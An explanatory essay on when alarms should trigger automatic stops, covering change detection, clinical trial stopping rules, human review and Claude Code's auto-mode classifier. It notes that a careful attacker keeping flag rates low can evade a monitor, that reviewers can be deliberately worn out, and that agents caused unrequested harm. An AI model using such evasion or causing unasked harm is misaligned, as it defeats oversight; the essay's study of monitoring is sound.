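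Lorden's approach makes no assumption about how often changes occur. The Russian mathematician Albert Shiryaev had earlier solved a Bayesian version, in which a change that hasn't yet begun has the same chance of beginning at each step. His procedure updates the probability that the change has happened after each observation and acts when that probability reaches a threshold. For a given probability that the alarm comes too early, no rule has a shorter average delay. The threshold can be set by weighing the harm of a false alarm against the harm of delay, but the procedure needs a base rate, which may be a guess for a new danger.

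Real detectors can be much slower than the theoretical limit. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) measured how many tokens (words or parts of words) a language model produces between starting to make something up and the alarm. With one false alarm allowed per 100 tokens, he estimates a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens. His best detectors caught fewer than a third of cases, with a delay of 11 to 13 tokens on those. Counting the misses, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. He attributes most of the gap to the detector's score, which captured less than a quarter of the information in the data. The estimated minimum is uncertain because it assumes the data follow a bell curve, and a detector built on that assumption did poorly.

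Accumulating evidence isn't always the best use of a weak signal. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* compared sequential tests with a simple cutoff on the latest score. On mathematics problems, the sequential tests caught more wrong solutions, but the cutoff caught them much earlier, about halfway through the solution. On one model's solutions, replacing the checking model's score with a signal that takes less compute cut the share of errors caught from over 90% to about 50% at a similar false alarm rate. Changing the procedure could not make up for that drop.

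### Dangers of unknown form

Calculating a likelihood ratio requires knowing how the data will look once the danger has begun. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021) say in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* that the normal pattern can reasonably be estimated accurately, but that the pattern after the change is "rarely completely known".

The invented monitor shows how a wrong guess about the attacker can make a rule miss a takeover. Its CUSUM is set to detect a rise in the share of flagged requests from 10% to 50%. If a more careful attacker raises the share only to 20%, the running total falls by 0.15 per request on average and keeps returning to zero, so the rule will almost never act even though flags have doubled. The same happens with any attacker who keeps the share below about 27%.

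Designing the rule for the careful attacker solves this problem but delays detection of the bolder one. With one false positive per 10,000 requests, a CUSUM built for a 20% share detects the careful attacker after about 207 requests and the bolder attacker after 32 instead of 18. When the form of the danger is uncertain, it may therefore be sensible to design for the weakest version worth stopping, if the extra delay in detecting stronger versions is tolerable.

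Another approach, which statisticians call a generalized likelihood ratio, is to compare the data with many possible forms of danger and use whichever fits best. This usually requires recalculating from past data at every step, so engineers limit it to a recent window. A short window, however, discards older evidence of a slow change.

Liang and colleagues show that detection becomes extremely poor unless evidence accumulates faster than the logarithm of the number of observations. A monitor is therefore poor at detecting a danger whose traces fade quickly enough after it begins. A growing danger is easier to detect. In a new wave of an epidemic, for example, each day's case count is more informative than the last. But if the people running the monitor keep updating the baseline from recent data, they may absorb a gradual change into it and never notice the change.

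The choice of measure can matter more than the choice of statistical test. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) warns that a measure poorly matched to the eventual change may have almost no power to detect it. Its method treats monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the bets have no expected profit, so large winnings are evidence of a change. The bets can be adjusted as information arrives, which lets the monitor adapt while still controlling false positives.

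A change may also be harmless. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists attacks, new user populations and model updates among the causes of change in a deployed system. A CUSUM could correctly detect any of these, so the company would still need to know which changes justify a stop.

### When waiting is worth more than acting

Waiting for more evidence reduces errors but delays action. It has an additional value when the intervention is irreversible, because acting now gives up the chance to decide later with better information. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, described this value in 1974, using the example of developing a wilderness that nobody could restore. The technical term is quasi-option value, which according to the OECD requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

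Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later developed the same idea for business investment. A firm that builds a factory usually can't get its money back, but it can often postpone building until it knows more about prices. So a project can be profitable on average and still not be worth starting today.

Suppose an alarm sounds in the invented system, and the only available response is to close an account permanently. L is 1,000 and F is 50, as before. An investigation would settle by tomorrow whether the danger is real, but a real danger would do 200 units of harm in the meantime. The expected gains over doing nothing are:

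| Probability of danger | Close now | Wait, then close if the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | −18.5 | 24 |
| 10% | 55 | 80 |
| 30% | 265 | 240 |

At 10% the probability is well above the break-even threshold of 4.8%, yet waiting is better. Let h be the harm that a real danger does during the wait. Closing now gains pL − (1 − p)F, and waiting gains p(L − h), so closing now is better only when

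p > F / (F + h).

This is the old threshold with h in place of L, and here it is 20%. If the danger would do no harm before tomorrow, h is zero and there is no reason to act today. If it would do all its harm overnight, h equals L and the threshold falls back to 4.8%. The original break-even formula is therefore correct only for a choice between acting now and never acting.

Irreversible harm from acting raises this threshold, and irreversible harm from waiting lowers it. If closing the account wrongly also destroyed the owner's data, F might be 500, and the threshold would rise to 71%. If harm during the wait is irreversible, h should include everything that later action can't recover. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, models a policy with unrecoverable costs that addresses pollution with permanent effects. The unrecoverable costs are a reason to wait,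 while the permanent damage is a reason to act before all the evidence is in.

Sims's *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* reports that in environmental economics the policy's costs often have the larger effect, and re-examines that result for damage that begins at a tipping point. There is no reason to expect the same balance for a machine or an AI system. A stop that somebody can lift the next day has a small F, and a fast-moving danger has a large h, so both favour acting immediately.

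The argument for waiting also depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed it would arrive with time, whatever anyone decided about development. Sometimes, though, the information depends on the decision. If investigators can examine a machine only when it is off, they learn nothing by waiting and have to stop it to get the information. If the only evidence comes from watching the machine run, stopping it prevents them from learning more.

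### Interim analyses in clinical trials

Medical researchers have decades of practice with these problems. Results in a clinical trial arrive patient by patient, and if a treatment is clearly working or killing people, it is wrong to continue just to reach the planned number of patients. But stopping is hard to reverse, because once doctors believe a treatment works, few patients will agree to a trial in which they may not get it.

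Researchers therefore look at the data at planned points before the trial ends, but each look adds another chance of a false positive. If the treatment has no effect and they stop as soon as a test is significant at the 5% level, they will wrongly find an effect about 14% of the time with five equally spaced looks. The figure would be 23% if each look used only new patients. It is lower because later looks include the earlier data, so their results are correlated.

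Stricter boundaries bring the overall rate back to 5%. Stuart Pocock proposed using the same stricter level at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed demanding extreme evidence early and almost ordinary evidence at the end. For five looks, the results have to fall below these p-values (the probability of data at least as extreme if the treatment has no effect):

| Look | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
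|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

The O'Brien–Fleming boundary suits a decision that is hard to reverse. An early stop gives up most of the information the trial would have produced, so only overwhelming evidence justifies it. Trials that stop early for benefit also tend to overestimate it, because they stop when chance has pushed the results upwards.

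An independent monitoring committee usually sees the interim results and recommends whether to continue the trial. Committees treat the boundaries as guidelines, because a single test leaves out side effects, results from other trials and whether an effect is medically plausible.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows the value of acting early. Doctors in the 1980s commonly gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, because people with many extra beats were more likely to die. In 1989, well before the trial was due to end, the researchers stopped treatment with two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Waiting for the planned sample would have led to more deaths in the trial, and many more among patients outside it who were taking the same drugs.

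Waiting for more evidence was the right decision in AML12, a British leukaemia trial. Early results suggested that five courses of chemotherapy roughly halved the risk of death compared with four. The committee thought an effect of that size implausible and let the trial continue. As more patients entered, the advantage shrank and then disappeared. Stopping early could have led doctors to give future patients an extra course of a toxic treatment for no benefit.

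Committees and sponsors can also act before the data reach a boundary. In 2004 the US National Institutes of Health ended the oestrogen-only part of the Women's Health Initiative, a large trial of hormone treatment. The results had crossed no boundary, and members of the monitoring board disagreed about whether to stop. But the hormone appeared to increase strokes and showed no benefit for heart disease, so healthy women had little to gain from continuing.

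These decisions depended on more than how surprising or statistically strong the results were. The heart drug results were at least as surprising as the leukaemia results, and a committee that distrusted every surprising result might have let patients go on dying. But the harm from waiting was much greater in the heart trial, and doctors could replace the drugs or simply stop prescribing them. A committee can weigh such differences when it sees the data, but the designers of an automatic rule have to foresee them and build them in, for example by requiring less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit.

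## When a human should confirm before anything happens

An automatic rule can use some of the judgment that a monitoring committee brings to a trial by sending each alarm to a person and doing nothing until that person confirms it. But a review takes time, during which a real danger does harm, and reviewers also make mistakes. Whether to require confirmation therefore depends on expected losses, just as whether to stop does, even where people want a human check on principle, as many do for nuclear weapons and, through legal oversight duties, for AI systems.

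### Passing on the doubtful cases

Engineers who build pattern recognition machines had to decide early on when a machine should pass a case to a person. If a digit in an address is unclear, a sorting machine can sort the letter by the most likely reading or pass it to a clerk. Engineers now call the second choice the reject option, and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for using it.

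Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and referring a case to a human carries a penalty of c. If p is the probability that the right answer is yes, the expected penalty is 1 − p for answering yes and p for answering no. The machine should therefore answer yes when p is above 1 − c, answer no when p is below c, and refer the case to a human when p is in between. According to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), the penalty for referring a case must be greater than the penalty for a correct answer and less than the penalty for an error. With only two possible answers, it must be less than half the penalty for an error, because a guess at even odds is wrong half the time.

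The rule requires p to be in the right range, but not to be exact. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), c is 0.2, and the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96 because both are above 0.8. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and recommends a separate cutoff for each class.

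The invented system assigns a loss of 1,000 to letting a harmful session run and 50 to a wrongful stop. Suppose a review added a loss of 1, and the reviewer answered at once and was never wrong. Asking the reviewer would then be better than letting the session run whenever p, the probability that the session is harmful, was above 0.1% (1/1,000). It would be better than stopping the session whenever p was below 98% (1 − 1/50). The reviewer should therefore see every alarm with p between 0.1% and 98%, which is almost all of them.

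### A person or a machine

Human reviewers, like automatic detectors, miss dangers and raise false alarms. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing between a person and a machine by calculating the expected loss of each. The calculation requires the miss rate and false-alarm rate of each. It also uses the base rate of dangers and the losses and benefits of each outcome, which are the same for either.

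Suppose that a person who watched every session in the invented system would catch 60% of the harmful ones and wrongly stop 0.1% of the harmless ones. The alarm catches 90% but wrongly stops 1%. Over a million sessions, the losses from missed harms and wrongful stops are:

| | One session in 10,000 is harmful | One session in 100 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm stops sessions automatically | 510,000 | 1,495,000 |
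| A person watches and stops sessions | 90,000 | 4,050,000 |

When harm is rare, most of the loss comes from wrongful stops, so the person does better despite missing four in ten harmful sessions. The alarm does better once more than about one session in 670 is harmful. Comparing their skills without considering the base rate can therefore give the wrong answer.

The table also leaves out the person's time. If that time counts as 1 unit per session, watching a million sessions would take a million units, ten times the harm that all the harmful sessions could do. Reviewing only the 10,089 sessions that set off the alarm would take about a hundredth as much time. In practice, it is usually more useful to ask which of the machine's alarms a person should see.

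### Ignoring, asking and acting

After an alarm, the company can let the session run, ask a reviewer, or stop the session at once. Letting it run has an expected loss of pL, and stopping it has one of (1 − p)F. For asking, let c be the cost of a review and d the damage that a real danger does before the reviewer answers. Let h be the share of true alarms that the reviewer confirms and a the share of false alarms that the reviewer confirms, so that here both letters describe the person and not the detector. The expected loss of asking is then

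c + p[h·d + (1 − h)L] + (1 − p)a·F.

Every review adds a loss of c. If the danger is real, the reviewer can limit the loss to d by confirming it; otherwise the full harm occurs. If there is no danger, a mistaken confirmation causes a wrongful stop.

Take a fairly good reviewer, with c = 1, d = 100, h = 0.9 and a = 0.1. The formula reduces to 6 + 185p, which gives these expected losses per alarm:

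| Probability of danger | Let it run | Ask first | Stop at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.0 | 6.9 | 49.8 |
| 0.9% (the single alarm) | 8.9 | 7.7 | 49.6 |
| 7.3% (two of three alarms, with some shared errors) | 73.0 | 19.5 | 46.4 |
| 25% (two of three alarms, independent errors) | 250.0 | 52.3 | 37.5 |

Asking a human to confirm is best when the probability that a stop is warranted is between about 0.7% and 19%. The gain from asking is largest at the break-even threshold of 4.8%, where the decision is most in doubt. The single alarm is far too weak to justify an automatic stop but just strong enough to justify a review. Over a million sessions, reviewing every alarm gains about 13,000 units compared with never stopping, while stopping on every alarm loses 410,000.

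The range depends heavily on how quickly the reviewer answers. If half the harm happened before the answer came, d would be 500 and asking would be best only between 1.3% and 7.4%. If all the harm happened before then, asking would never be worthwhile.

### Stopping first and asking afterwards

The company could also stop the session provisionally and have a reviewer confirm or lift the stop. Suppose the interruption costs 5 units whether or not the danger is real. It prevents the damage d that would otherwise occur during the review, which matters only if the danger is real and the reviewer goes on to confirm it. Stopping first is therefore better than asking first when

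p·h·d > 5, or p > 5/90 ≈ 5.6%.

With all four options available, the best one at each probability is:

| Probability of danger | Smallest expected loss |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7% | Let the session run |
| 0.7% to 5.6% | Ask first |
| 5.6% to 27% | Stop provisionally, then ask |
| Above 27% | Stop without a review |

At the top of the scale, review does more harm than good, because this reviewer mistakenly lifts one rightful stop in ten. The boundary between asking first and stopping first moves in proportion to the harm the interruption does. If a provisional stop did less than about two thirds of a unit of harm, asking first would never be the best choice. Anyone who wants a human to confirm before anything happens therefore has to show that even a brief pause would do substantial harm. Pausing a program for a minute usually doesn't, but grounding an aircraft or halting a hospital's computers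 may.

A rule that requires human confirmation must also specify what happens if nobody answers. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts only if a human approves, while at level 6 it acts unless a human vetoes the action within a limited time. Suppose that the hypothetical danger, if real, has already done 100 units of damage by the deadline, and that the reviewer's silence is no evidence either way. A stop can then prevent only the remaining 900 units, so the break-even formula gives 50/950, or 5.3%. If the probability that the danger is real is higher than that, the stop should go ahead without an answer.

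Some combat aircraft have a level 6 system. When the computer predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot doesn't respond, the computer takes control and pulls up. Inagaki also describes a simulation in which he and two colleagues compared several levels during an emergency procedure for a leaking steam generator in a nuclear plant. The tasks took the least time on average at level 6, but level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the operator, put the least mental load on the operator.

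### When there are only seconds to decide

An engine failure during takeoff leaves almost no time for a review. For each takeoff, pilots calculate a speed called V1 from the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should abort the takeoff. At V1 or above, the pilot should continue, climb and make an emergency landing. The rule is clear and its trigger is numerical, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, interpret it, decide and begin to slow the aircraft. A blown tyre or a bird strike can feel like a failed engine, and the alert itself may be false.

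Inagaki built a probability model of this decision in which the sensor can err, the pilot can misread the situation or hesitate, and the harm from a wrong or late decision varies with the circumstances. By comparing expected losses after an alert has sounded, Inagaki proved that the pilot should decide in some situations and the computer in others. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should decide when the aircraft has almost reached V1 and the pilot may be unable to tell whether the engine has really failed. At speeds in between, who should decide depends on the situation.

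The result follows the same logic as the three-way rule. Early in the takeoff, a second's hesitation does little damage, so the pilot's judgment is worth waiting for. Near V1, a late decision to stop can send the aircraft off the end of the runway, and d grows too quickly for the pilot's judgment to make up for it. Unlike a suspended computer session, an aircraft at that speed has no provisional stop, because continuing and braking are both commitments.

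Inagaki also considered whether a better display would let the pilot keep the decision throughout. The message "Engine failure" means stop before V1 and go after it, so the pilot has to interpret it when there is little time. He proposed displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead. But in later experiments he ran with two colleagues, decisions were less accurate with the better display alone than when authority passed between human and computer.

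Another remedy is to delay the alarm. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, the fire bell may not sound until the aircraft reaches a set height, such as 400 feet, or until a set time after V1, such as 25 seconds. The designers decided in advance that the crew could do nothing useful with the information before then.

A captain's account in AINonline's *Should pilots rethink go no go decision V1* (2015) shows how little a human can check in that time. Runik, who flew Boeing 747s for Delta Air Lines, was taking off from Tokyo when a red warning about the flaps appeared just before V1. If he had forgotten to set them, the aircraft would have been about 100 knots too slow to fly safely. He continued the takeoff, and the aircraft climbed normally. He didn't realize until he was above 10,000 feet that the alarm had to be false, because wrongly set flaps would have set it off when he first applied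 takeoff power.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) reached similar conclusions about industrial plants without a formal model. If a process can run safely for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong, a manual shutdown is acceptable. If shutting down is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If such a response is impossible and the failure would be unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

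### How reviewers go wrong

The three-way rule was based on a reviewer who confirms true alarms nine times as often as false ones. If the reviewer instead confirms both equally often, the expected loss from asking is an average of the losses from stopping late and from not stopping, plus the loss from the review itself. Asking can then never have the smallest expected loss of the three options. A reviewer who always agrees with the alarm only delays the automatic stop, while always dismissing it leads to the same result as doing nothing, with the added work of a review. Research has found both tendencies among reviewers.

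Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without properly considering other information. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) summarizes earlier experiments in which people supervised a simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid gave a diagnosis that participants could check against the system's readings. When the diagnosis was wrong, 21% of participants in one study and 75% in another followed it anyway. Most of those who followed it hadn't made the necessary checks, and only a minority of those who had checked everything made the mistake. The tendency was weaker in people who had seen the aid fail during training.

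But checking doesn't always help. Manzey and colleagues' own experiments suggest that some people look at contradictory readings and dismiss them, while others look without taking them in. In another study they describe, pilots with an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft made more correct decisions than unaided pilots when the aid was right, and fewer when it was wrong. Wrong advice reduced correct decisions more when the aid recommended an action than when it only described the problem.

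The opposite tendency is the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to warnings that are usually false. A reviewer who dismissed all the invented detector's alarms without looking would be right more than 99% of the time and prevent no harm. *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation* (Inagaki, 1995) gives distrust of the warning system as one reason it is unwise to insist on human control in every situation.

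Operators' attention lapses even when they don't distrust the machine. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled how reviewer fatigue affects a rule that sends an AI agent's risky actions to a human. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running commands on a computer.) The model assumes the reviewer is perfectly reliable for a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, to a minimum of 20%. With that number set at 25, and a set of 125 mostly difficult actions, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the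 dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions reduced that to 42%.

The study assumed this fatigue and did not measure it in people, so the decline follows directly from the assumption. The model extends the three-way rule by letting alarms affect each other. Each review costs c and also lowers h for every later alarm, so the lower limit for asking should be higher than the 0.7% calculated for one alarm at a time.

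Some evidence from practice suggests that reviewers grow less strict. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code changes proposed by AI agents. Their approval rate was 14.5 percentage points higher in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. The changes hadn't become smaller, and the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything, since approval of changes written by humans fell over the same period. The approval rate alone isn't enough to tell whether the reviewers had grown careless or had learned that the agents' work was usually sound, in which case approving more of it was reasonable.

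### An experiment with planted commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user for permission before running commands or changing files. In "auto mode", a classifier checks the commands instead and blocks those it labels dangerous. Anthropic made this mode the default on several plans in August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that it became the default on every plan in a later version.

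To support the change, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom the company hired through a research vendor. Partway through each tester's session, the experiment replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier caught 800 that testers had approved and missed 6 that testers had blocked. Testers blocked about 17% of the planted commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

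Anthropic sells the product and was defending a decision to change it, so an independent replication would be valuable. The testers also had little at stake, because they worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake could not damage their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Developers protecting their own work might be more careful, but they might also be less careful because they answer approval requests all day, and in ordinary use people approve 97% of these requests.

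The experiment didn't measure how often testers block harmless commands. Users reject about 3% of all requests, most of which are probably harmless, so 0.03 is a plausible illustration for a. Putting this and h = 0.136 into the three-way rule, with the other values unchanged, gives:

| Reviewer | Asking is best between | Largest saving per alarm |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0.9, a = 0.1 | 0.7% and 19% | 33 units |
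| h = 0.136, a = 0.03 | 2% and 5% | 3 units |
| h = 0.05, a = 0.03 | never | none |

With reviewers like the testers, the company should ignore the single alarm, because its 0.9% probability is now below the range in which asking a reviewer is worthwhile. The last row uses the testers' performance after 50 requests, when a review is not worthwhile at any probability. In Claude Code the command waits for an answer, so no damage occurs during the wait, but setting d to zero hardly changes the second row. The testers approved the commands, and giving them more time would not have solved that problem.

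These figures don't apply directly to every human review. The testers were answering routine requests, almost none of which were dangerous. Someone who received one alarm a week, and knew that a quarter of the alarms were real, would probably check each one more carefully.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because an AI model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

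An automated reviewer can also confirm alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier with two stages. A quick first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless commands and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage reviewed only the flagged commands, cutting false positives to 0.4% but raising misses to 17%. So the second stage confirmed about 89% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, slightly better overall than the good reviewer in the invented system. The 89% figure is rough because it rests on only 52 dangerous commands, and the false positive rate comes from data from Anthropic's own employees.

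An independent test produced much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was deliberately left vague. Overall, auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. Among the 160 actions that the classifier itself judged, it blocked 29.7% of the unacceptable ones and 31.9% of the acceptable ones, so a block on these tasks was no evidence that the action was unacceptable.

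Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's figures, because their tasks were unlike ordinary use. They also ran their test before the August version of auto mode, which Anthropic had strengthened. Anthropic's experiment shows that the classifier is far better than inattentive people at recognizing obviously dangerous commands. It doesn't show whether the classifier or people are better at judging ambiguous ones, and Ji and colleagues didn't test human reviewers.

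People seem to have an advantage there. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) may or may not have meant to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The user knows which and can say so. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

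### What makes confirmation worth having

A reviewer needs time to understand the situation as well as to answer. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see how the process was behaving. Someone called in by an alarm starts without that knowledge and, if the decision is urgent, has to make it with very little information. The delay d should therefore include the time the reviewer needs to catch up. If that makes the delay too long, a provisional stop can give the reviewer that time, provided the system allows one.

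The reviewer also needs information that the detector didn't use, because someone who sees only the detector's score can't independently check it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports and found that weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases the request for approval was uninformative. For instance, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

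*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested how showing reviewers more information affected their approvals. Giving them the relevant evidence accounted for most of the reduction in unsafe approvals. A summary of the action's consequences appeared to help further and made decisions faster, though the size of that effect is uncertain. Reviewers with the summary also approved slightly fewer harmless requests. According to the study, a confident but wrong summary could itself cause automation bias, so each claim in it should link to evidence the reviewer can inspect.

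Requests for confirmation have to be few enough that people still read them. In 80 of the 290 reports, approval was automatic, and some users had chosen this because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests for single commands but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but they show that people disagree with the agent when the question seems worth their attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft favours sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to humans, and describes work at Google DeepMind on attacks that would deliberately wear reviewers out. Claude Code's auto mode prompts the user after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in a session, by which point the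 repeated blocks are evidence that something needs attention.

Finally, the reviewer's decision has to take effect. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus approaching Nagoya, in Japan, accidentally switched the autopilot to a mode that abandons the landing and climbs. He knew which mode it was in but still wanted to land, and he didn't follow the procedure for cancelling it. As he pushed the aircraft down, the autopilot treated his force on the controls as a disturbance and pushed harder the other way. The aircraft crashed. Inagaki describes the crash as a conflict between the intentions of human and machine. It also shows that a right to override is of little use if people get the override procedure wrong under pressure.

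## What the automatic response should do and how it ends

In the invented system, the response has nearly always been to stop the session, which loses 50 units if the alarm is false. But the people who write the rule choose the response as well as the trigger, and their choice of response largely determines F.

### A ladder of responses

Suppose the company can also restrict a suspicious session so that the session can read files but not change or send anything. A restriction averts 600 of the 1,000 units of harm and causes a loss of 5 if the session is harmless. The threshold for restricting a session is 5/(5 + 600), or 0.8%, so the single alarm, at 0.9%, is just enough to trigger a restriction.

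The company now has to compare a full stop with a restriction and not only with doing nothing. A stop averts 400 units more if the danger is real and loses 45 more if it isn't. With 1 marking the milder response and 2 the stronger one, the stop is better when

p > (F₂ − F₁) / ((F₂ − F₁) + (L₂ − L₁)) = 45/445 ≈ 10.1%.

The expected gains over doing nothing are:

| Probability of danger | Restrict the session | Stop it |
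|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −2.0 | −44.8 |
| 0.9% (the single alarm) | 0.4 | −40.6 |
| 7.3% (two of three alarms, with some shared errors) | 39.2 | 26.7 |
| 25% (two of three alarms, independent errors) | 146.3 | 212.5 |

Adding a restriction as a milder response roughly doubles the stop's threshold, from 4.8% to 10.1%, because the restriction already averts much of the harm. A milder response is worth adding only if its ratio of F to L is lower than the stop's ratio of 0.05, so a restriction that loses 5 units when it is wrong has to avert more than 100 when it is right. A warning that attackers ignore may fail this test even though it does almost no damage.

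Designers of computer security systems have proposed similar ladders. *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) sets two thresholds on a user's risk score and has four responses: doing nothing, monitoring, escalating the case and suspending access. Above the upper threshold, the system adopts the most restrictive response that any member of a committee recommends. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) sets a single threshold on the risk score of a chatbot conversation. Once the score crosses it, the paper recommends that the system ask what the user intends, then add obstacles such as extra confirmations, then switch to a more conservative model, and end the session if the risk persists. Going up one step at a time lets the system learn from the user's reaction to each step, but a fast-moving danger may cause harm before the system reaches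 the strongest response. A very strong alarm should therefore trigger that response directly.

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) proposes that the more permanent an action is, the more confidence an AI agent should need before taking it. The same rule works for interventions, and it is often easier to judge whether a response can be undone than to add up its losses. But F also includes harm that remains after the response is reversed. If a company switches a hospital's computers back on after an hour, patients may already have suffered harm that can't be undone.

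### Safe states and dangerous stops

A stop prevents harm only if it leaves the system in a safe state, in which it does no damage even if no one acts. Perez compares escalators, process plants and railways, where reaching a safe state is difficult in different ways.

A stationary escalator is safe, but a sudden stop can make riders fall. For ordinary stops, an escalator can use a "glide stop", which slows the steps gently to rest within 60 inches. That is a long way for someone whose clothing is caught, so the emergency button stops the steps at once. Washington's transit authority didn't publicize its buttons at first because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

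In a chemical plant, the running process may keep heat and pressure under control. An abrupt halt can then cause the runaway reaction or toxic release it was meant to prevent, so engineers decide in advance the order in which equipment shuts down. They also provide several layers of protection. Operators respond to alarms, an automatic system shuts the plant down if a measurement crosses a threshold, and relief valves and physical containment limit the damage if that fails. Because a badly executed shutdown is dangerous, US federal law assigns emergency shutdowns to qualified operators. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California changed its refinery rules so that any employee may recommend a shutdown, but the qualified operator in charge of the unit decides whether to carry it out.

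A stopped train may be safe in itself but endanger the train behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898 required the rear guard of a train stopped on the line to walk back at least three quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box first, and clip small explosive charges to the rail. A driver who set one off had to stop and then proceed cautiously, treating the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

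Sometimes it is safer to continue to a suitable stopping place than to stop immediately. If a passenger on a modern train pulls the alarm at a platform, the brakes apply. Between stations, the alarm only alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform, where people can get out. This is sensible, but passengers need to know that somebody has received the alarm. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

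A safe state also has to last. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, in Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which kept their pressure only while a locomotive was running. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. This was a reasonable response to the fire, but it cut off the air supply to the brakes. The pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people.

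Some systems can't safely stop working completely. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) therefore sets a stricter test for keeping control of groups of AI agents. Some authorized intervention must be able to make the prohibited effect rare without giving up the service people need.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

An aircraft in flight is a system of this kind, so an automatic response has to act while the pilots keep flying. The Boeing 737 MAX's engines are larger than its predecessor's and are mounted higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), they made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. In manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS pushed the nose down when the angle passed a threshold, by moving the horizontal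 stabilizer, a surface on the tail.

The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, describes several flaws in the original rule. A single sensor could trigger it. Each activation moved the stabilizer another increment, regardless of how far it had already moved. Pilots could counter the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel, but releasing a switch reset MCAS. If the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

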